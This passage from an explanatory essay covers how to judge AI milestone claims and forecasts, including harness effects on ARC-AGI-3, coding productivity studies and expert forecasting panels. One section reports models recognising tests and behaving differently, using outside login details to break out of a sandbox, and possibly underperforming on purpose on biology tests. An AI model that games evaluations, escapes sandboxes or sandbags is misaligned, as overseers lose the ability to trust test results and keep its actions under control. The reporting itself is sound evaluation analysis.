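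With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its private reasoning is lost between moves. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
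|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Memory helped Astra far more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

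The standard harness compares models under the same bare conditions, while the adapter measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its maker designed for it. News reports mixed results from the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent under the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the gap is 54.9 points, which is still enormous but smaller than the 92.1 points that coverage implied.

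The adapter score is the better guide to whether a milestone has been reached, provided the harness contains no hints about the tasks. A milestone concerns what a system can do, and customers use models with memory switched on. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's account of the adapter doesn't support that explanation for these games, since it describes only the two memory features.

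Neither score is strong evidence of how well an AI would do ordinary work. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In an office, colleagues can change the goal partway through a task.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it was increasing in late 2026. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the GPT-6.2 system card as quoted by thezvi. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2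 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

One of Anthropic's own tests shows why a better score can be hard to interpret. The company gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5 used outside files or login details in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The newest model may have learned to respect its limits, or it may have been better at recognising a test.

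Awareness does not seem to be the whole explanation. Anthropic also examined models' internal states during a separate set of behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were thus almost equally aware, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests differ.

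cheema's main complaint is that the 43 per cent doesn't show whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An experiment on an earlier model shows how one could find out. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious situations, it mentioned tests much less often and in some cases behaved worse, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* explains. It still behaved at least as well as previous Claude models. Its good results were therefore partly an effect of recognising the test and partly a real improvement.

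A model can also score below its real ability if it recognises a test of dangerous skills and holds back. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this. It scored slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, although one outside evaluator found large improvements. That is possible, but the evaluator's tests may measure different skills from OpenAI's, and a small drop can be chance.

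For the computer-work milestone, the greater risk is that tests make an agent's behaviour look better than it is. An agent might be careful with payments and private files in a test and less careful in real work. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution to it that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Audits of agents' real work, such as checking a random sample of a year's payments, would help because they don't depend on a realistic simulation of an office.

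### More code, but how much more software?

Even when an AI system's ability is real, its output may be less useful than it looks. The best-known example is a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and the tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

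The trial used tools from early 2025, and its result no longer describes current ones. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, estimated that returning participants finished about 18 per cent faster with AI, although the margin of error included no gain. METR considered the estimate unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers by then refused to work without AI or withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

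Later research counted what programmers produced. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which somebody usually reviews before accepting it. The count doesn't measure how large or useful the changes were.

In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Where coding activity rose by 180 per cent, each release took more than twice as much of it as before.

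Some of the extra activity may have gone into better releases, which a count of releases would miss, and new projects need time to find users. But much of it was probably held up by work that AI had not sped up, such as reviewing changes and deciding what people want. These studies also measure people who use AI, so they don't test whether an agent could do the job alone. They do show that measurements of code or pull requests aren't enough to support a claim about finished software.

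### Scores that are too low

A failed test, which sceptics of a milestone often cite, shows only that a particular model failed with a particular harness, budget and set of instructions. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and poor elicitation can hide most of an ability.

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which could solve open problems in mathematics, played the simple puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, the software that connected the model to the games. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When the harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting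 it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, and it ran this test itself on games that anyone can study. But ARC Prize later found a similarly large effect for Astra on games it does not publish, which makes the explanation convincing. The model already had the ability, and the original test mostly measured how well it could play without a memory.

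Testing with a small budget can also understate a model's ability, and it doesn't always save money. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort for about $38,000 and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort for about $26,000. OpenAI runs its own capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do, but a better harness could raise the score further.

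Safety restrictions cause a less obvious error. When Fable 5.2's filters block a request, an older model answers instead: Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Someone who tested the public product on such tasks could therefore be scoring a weaker model. Testing Mythos 5.2, which lacks the strictest filters, would give a better idea of what the underlying model can do.

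The evidence may also be out of date. A careful study may take a year to design, run and publish. If time horizons double every four months, the newest models by then will have horizons eight times as long as those of the models studied. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a milestone is still out of reach, even if it was correct about the older models.

### Reading a milestone claim

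Someone who reads that AI has reached a milestone, or has failed to, can ask:

- Does the claim fix the task, the success rate, the human help, the cost and the conditions? If it gives a percentage, is that the share of whole tasks completed or, as in some OSWorld results, partial credit?
- Which model, harness, reasoning effort and budget produced the result? If the claim compares two models, did both have the same set-up?
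- Who chose the tasks, ran the test and marked the answers? Has anyone without a stake in the result repeated it?
- Could the model have seen the answers in training or found them during the test? How did the evaluators treat cheating, which changed one model's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270?
- Has anyone checked a sample of the passes as well as the failures?
- Did the model show signs of recognising the test, and does its record in real use agree with the result?
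- Does the test measure the thing claimed, or something that merely tends to go with it, such as lines of code?
- If the claim is that AI can't do something, how old was the model, and how hard did the testers try to get it to succeed?

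## How the dates are forecast and how earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts from 2024 to early 2026 underestimated how fast AI test scores and revenue would rise, though some overestimated it. In November 2026 one well-known team concluded that AI would probably become able to take over AI research in 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large panel had forecast AGI for 2050. Different definitions explain some of this gap, but the two groups also expect very different futures.

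### Writing a question that someone can settle

Each year the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report*, with predictions for the next twelve months that he grades a year later. He judged two of his ten predictions from 2025 right, five partly right and three wrong. A prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them to be judged right. The last prediction on his list for the coming year reads only "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that this prediction comes without a definition, so nobody can say in advance what would make it wrong.

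"AI can do AI research" has the same fault. One way to turn it into a forecasting question is:

> Will an outside auditor report by 31 December 2027 that one AI system completed at least 50 of 100 AI research tasks? The tasks must be drawn at random from a leading company's records, and each must be one that would take a skilled researcher four to eight hours. The system may receive no help after the first instruction and may cost no more than $900 a task, including failed attempts. The researcher who needed the result decides whether it is acceptable. If no auditor reports by the deadline, the answer is no.

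The $900 is six hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. Because of the last sentence, a forecaster has to predict both whether AI can do the work and whether someone will check.

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks allow a rough forecast of the first. Its agents completed 13 per cent of four- to eight-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 35 per cent in October. Success rates can't rise in a straight line for ever, because they stop at 100 per cent. Forecasters therefore often extend the log odds of success instead, which for a success rate *p* are

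ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If the log odds keep rising at the same speed, the agents reach 50 per cent in early 2027. If the question requires 90 tasks out of 100 instead of 50, the date moves to early 2028. Both wordings are reasonable descriptions of an AI that can do research tasks, and they differ by a year with the same data and the same trend. (Two measurements are too few to trust either date.)

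The rule on human help matters as much. In the months before September, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks of this length that OpenAI's agents completed. If that was still true in October, and both figures describe the same kind of task, the agents were completing more than 70 per cent with occasional help. In that case, the answer to a question that allowed such help would already have been "yes".

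If the milestone is defined in terms of whole research questions, its date can't be extrapolated from a trend. In the shadow evaluations described earlier, the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two failures are not enough to establish a trend, so a forecaster would have to rely on judgement.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts given as probabilities is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives event *i* a probability *fᵢ*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over *N* events is

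Brier score = ((*f*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*f*_N − *o*_N)²) / *N*

Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana gives an 80 per cent chance that the best 80 per cent time horizon will pass three hours this year, and a 30 per cent chance that it will pass ten. It reaches five hours. Her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so her score is their average, 0.065. Ben gives chances of 95 per cent and 70 per cent. His error is smaller than Ana's on the first forecast (0.0025) but much larger on the second (0.49), so he scores 0.246, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving 50 per cent for both.

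The score also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *f*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* = *p*. Exaggerating to get attention or hedging to avoid embarrassment makes the expected score worse.

Forecasts of AI milestones are hard to evaluate because so few of the important ones have come due. A forecast of AGI in 2050 can't be scored for decades unless AGI arrives early. People therefore judge AI forecasters mainly by their predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but a good record on those may not mean they can predict the more important milestones.

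### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to fit a curve to past values of some measure and read off when it will reach a chosen value. This assumes that the growth will continue and that reaching the chosen value shows that AI has the ability in question. If METR's time horizon is extended this way, AI would succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person a working month by some point between 2027 and 2029, depending on the doubling time.

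Many of the errors came from choosing between an old trend and a new one. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts along with other people's. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The faster progress since 2024 continued, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would, so his forecasts often lay halfway between the old pace and the new one.

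Todd also thinks he misread percentages. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large as one from 10 to 20. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two percentage points will predict 6 per cent, but steady progress on the log-odds scale would give about 8.

### Adding what the benchmark leaves out

Extending a trend in test scores only predicts when AI will pass the test. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to predict when AI would have the underlying ability. It estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for what the tests left out, such as working in large code bases or without constant feedback. This corrects an obvious fault in plain extrapolation, but nobody can measure the gaps between the tests and real work. If there are six gaps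 and each takes one to six months to close, the total is anywhere from six months to three years.

The group's later model simulates how automation speeds up research. Its first important milestone is the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model originally used METR's time horizons to decide how capable an AI must be to reach this point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

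In August the team therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It extrapolates the doubling of uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If uplift is 1.5 and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, the excess grows from 0.5 to 8 in two years, so uplift reaches 9. If staff had exaggerated and the true starting value was only 1.25, uplift would reach 9 six months later. Inflated self-reports thus change the forecast fairly little. The uplift that counts as full automation matters more, since requiring 33 instead of 9 would add a year.

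The team took METR's November report on Anthropic to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by then. A forecaster who had said 4 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.92 for that event. One such miss doesn't refute a model, because events with a 4 per cent chance do happen. But a rival forecaster who had said 30 per cent would now deserve 7.5 times as much credence, relative to the team's model, as before.

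The size of the miss depends on a guess, however. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If Anthropic's overall speed-up was only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI's own contribution would be 1.24, which is within the range Greenblatt expected.

The November update mostly forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It gets these dates:

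| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

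The extension of research taste requires only that the recent pace continue, not that it accelerate further. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) puts that pace at about 29 index points a year, up from about 15.

The five dates rely heavily on information from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. If Anthropic's index exaggerates progress, or its staff overrate their own speed, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The February date has a further weakness, because the team kept only the few simulations in which the surprise happened. That is the right procedure if the model is sound and the surprise was an unlikely outcome, but if the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may also be wrong about what comes next. Adding a second condition, an estimate of the speed-up in May, moved the date later.

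Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warn that the post may contain errors. All of them now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance a little below one half and says many people are now making updates they should have made months earlier.

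### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) says its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions) and 1,400 members of the public. Combining many opinions cancels out individual errors but not errors that most of the panel share.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published its estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short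 of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' answer matches the old trend of doubling every seven months, which gives growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd predicted.

The panel's longer-range forecast is harder to understand. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Combined with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, their 2030 date implies that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to almost three years. The experts may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

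LEAP's best-known miss was its forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

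The experts' forecast was too low, but the gap is smaller than it sounds because the hard set had only 15 problems. They forecast 14 per cent, or about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. The problems also change every few months. Todd gives the best result for the end of 2025 as 53 per cent, which would be eight of 15 problems. FRI had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

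Panel forecasts are also easy to misread. For LEAP's first report, panellists forecast what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. Their forecast was 23 per cent, which the report appeared to present as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress very unlikely may still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the report after readers pointed out the error, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

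The panel's date for AGI is easy to misread in a similar way. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the much-quoted median of 2050 assumes that they will. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent later, in roughly 2057. (An overall chance of 50 per cent requires 62.5 per cent among the cases in which AGI arrives, and the experts' figures for those cases are 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.) By the same arithmetic, the experts' forecasts imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

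AI may soon make such panels much cheaper. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on standard questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Many AI timelines are conditional forecasts because they assume that nobody slows development.

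### Surveys of researchers and open platforms

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It mainly asks them when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they saw a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the first survey (45 years away), 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024 (18 years away), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

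In the 2024 survey, researchers who were asked when every *occupation* could be automated gave a date of 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The two dates ought to be close, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. The people who ran the survey can't fully explain the difference. It suggests that many respondents have no settled view of the date and are reacting to the wording.

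Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

Some of the survey's nearer forecasts can already be tested. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that in 2023 researchers gave at least even odds that AI could fine-tune a large language model on its own by 2028. Agents were doing this with small models by March 2026. The researchers' forecast for mathematics appears to have been far too late. Todd notes that the December 2024 survey predicted AI would solve a problem such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions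 with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof.

Anyone can enter a forecast on the platform Metaculus and change it later. In July 2026 about 1,900 forecasters put the first "general AI system" at October 2032. The forecast at the end of 2024 was about 2031. Between those dates, the best 50 per cent time horizon rose from 40 minutes to at least 16 hours.

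Forecast dates can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. If someone thinks AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the date by which they give it a 50 per cent chance is always about six and a half years away, so that date moves a year later with every year that passes. The Metaculus forecast put AGI about six years away in both 2024 and 2026. Its forecasters evidently treated the new test results as roughly what they had expected, or as irrelevant. The question also requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and to assemble a complicated model car, a skill that better mathematics scores do little to demonstrate.

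### AI 2027

A written scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional AI company month by month until its systems take over AI research. The authors wrote each period by working out what would follow from the previous one, and they discarded their first complete version.

Detail makes a scenario more useful, but it also makes it almost certain that some part will be wrong. If a story contains 20 independent claims and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12 per cent. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, described this trade-off in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) and said the team had aimed for the most plausible story at that level of detail.

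The authors later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were later, after many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. For example, a forecaster might give 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to each of the next few years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent.

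Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster because of a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, praises its accuracy. Some of its events, such as American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy, happened two or three years earlier than he predicted. The wave of AI propaganda it described mostly did not appear.

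In early 2026 the AI Futures Project reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen in May 2028. By August the group put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, according to Todd, which would move that date to between June 2027 and February 2028.

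The measures behind these averages moved at very different rates. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group said that revenue and company valuations together had moved at 80 per cent of the predicted pace, but coding uplift at only 17 per cent. Much of that low figure came from a revised estimate of the initial uplift. By September 2026 the scenario's leading company was supposed to have annual revenue of $38 billion, and Anthropic had about $65 billion.

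If METR's estimate is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario by November. But Naam finds that on OpenAI's real research tasks, the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. How accurate the scenario looks overall depends on how much weight each measure gets.

### Companies' own targets

A company that announces a date for its own product can improve its chances of meeting that date by hiring people, buying chips or interpreting the goal loosely. OpenAI promised an automated research intern by September 2026 and met that target on time, though by its own loose definition. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Without a published threshold and an outside judge, OpenAI will again decide whether it has succeeded.

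Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a testable prediction and gave it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. It also said it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted some intermediate steps, which would have shown earlier whether the forecast was on course.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has changed his AGI forecast the most in a year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he said five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October. He also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to give that language less weight as a forecast. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that his colleague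 Sundar Pichai told investors in October that recursive self-improvement would speed up Google's work over the next twelve months. Pichai didn't say by how much, so almost any result over that year would be consistent with his claim.

Company leaders' forecasts have still been fairly accurate. Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast better than most panels.

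### What the misses have in common

Many of the underestimates of 2025 and 2026 have the same cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters gave too much weight to the years before. A forecaster who missed the acceleration would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons alike. Ten underestimates with this shared cause are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than ten unrelated ones.

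Forecasts for 2025 alone often erred in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants in one survey had expected higher benchmark scores than the models achieved. A forecaster reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her December 2024 predictions were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. People who answer such surveys follow AI closely, which may be why they erred differently from LEAP's broader panel.

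Underestimates of progress can also be identified sooner than overestimates. If a model reaches a score in 2026 that someone predicted for 2030, we know immediately that the forecast was wrong, whereas a forecast that is too optimistic about 2030 can't be proved wrong until then. Any count made in the meantime, including Todd's, will therefore overrepresent forecasts that were too slow.

These misses also don't show that the dates for broad abilities are too late, because scores can rise faster than usefulness. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Forecasters also disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, an AI company, both expect high benchmark scores, but the founders think the scores are weaker evidence of when AI will match people at everything.

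### The dates in late 2026

The table groups current forecasts by the milestone they come closest to. A single year is the forecaster's even-odds date unless the entry says otherwise. The table also includes two forecasts not given above. One is from May 2026 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which The Decoder reported. The other is Lifland's spring date for the Automated Coder, from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

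| Milestone | What exactly has to happen | Who forecasts it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer work | Most LEAP panellists agree that a product on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the human cost | LEAP experts | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| | The same | LEAP superforecasters | 2047, on the same condition |
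| | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts' respondents | 2042 |
| | Every occupation can be automated | AI Impacts' respondents | 2098 |
| Long tasks | 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | LEAP superforecasters, experts, public | 2028, 2030, 2037 |
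| Self-improvement | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Kokotajlo; Lifland (spring 2026) | Mid-2028; mid-2030 |
| | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best people without AI | Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| | The same | thezvi | Under 50% in 2027 |
| | An AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | Jack Clark | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
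| | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | OpenAI (a target) | March 2028 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's spring forecasts for the Automated Coder are out of date, because an AI that can replace researchers can presumably replace programmers too. The table has no rows for cheap agent creation or laboratory control because these forecasters give no dates for them as defined in the earlier sections.

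Among these groups, the wording of the question usually changes the forecast date more than the choice of forecaster does. Forecasts from AI Impacts' respondents shifted by 56 years when the question changed from tasks to occupations, and LEAP's experts put eight-hour software tasks 20 years before AGI. Experts and superforecasters given the same question differ by only three years on AGI and two on eight-hour tasks.

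Researchers disagree even about whether self-improving AI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would help to build a better version of itself, which would then continue the process with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26 per cent said this already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent said it would take between 3 and 25 years. The poll is small, but people who look at the same AI systems are unlikely to differ that much about the facts, so many of them must disagree about how much human involvement counts as little.

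The largest gap in the table is between Lifland and colleagues, who give AI that beats top experts at virtually everything a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, and LEAP's experts, who give AGI about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. Definitions can't explain this gap, because the two events are similar and LEAP's is in some ways easier, since it requires only 90th-percentile performance and allows the AI to cost more than a person. LEAP's requirements for a commercial product and the panel's agreement might add a few years. LEAP's experts also answered before METR's report, which led Lifland to move his own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The remaining gap of a decade or more reflects a disagreement about whether AI that speeds up its own development will soon be able to do everything else.
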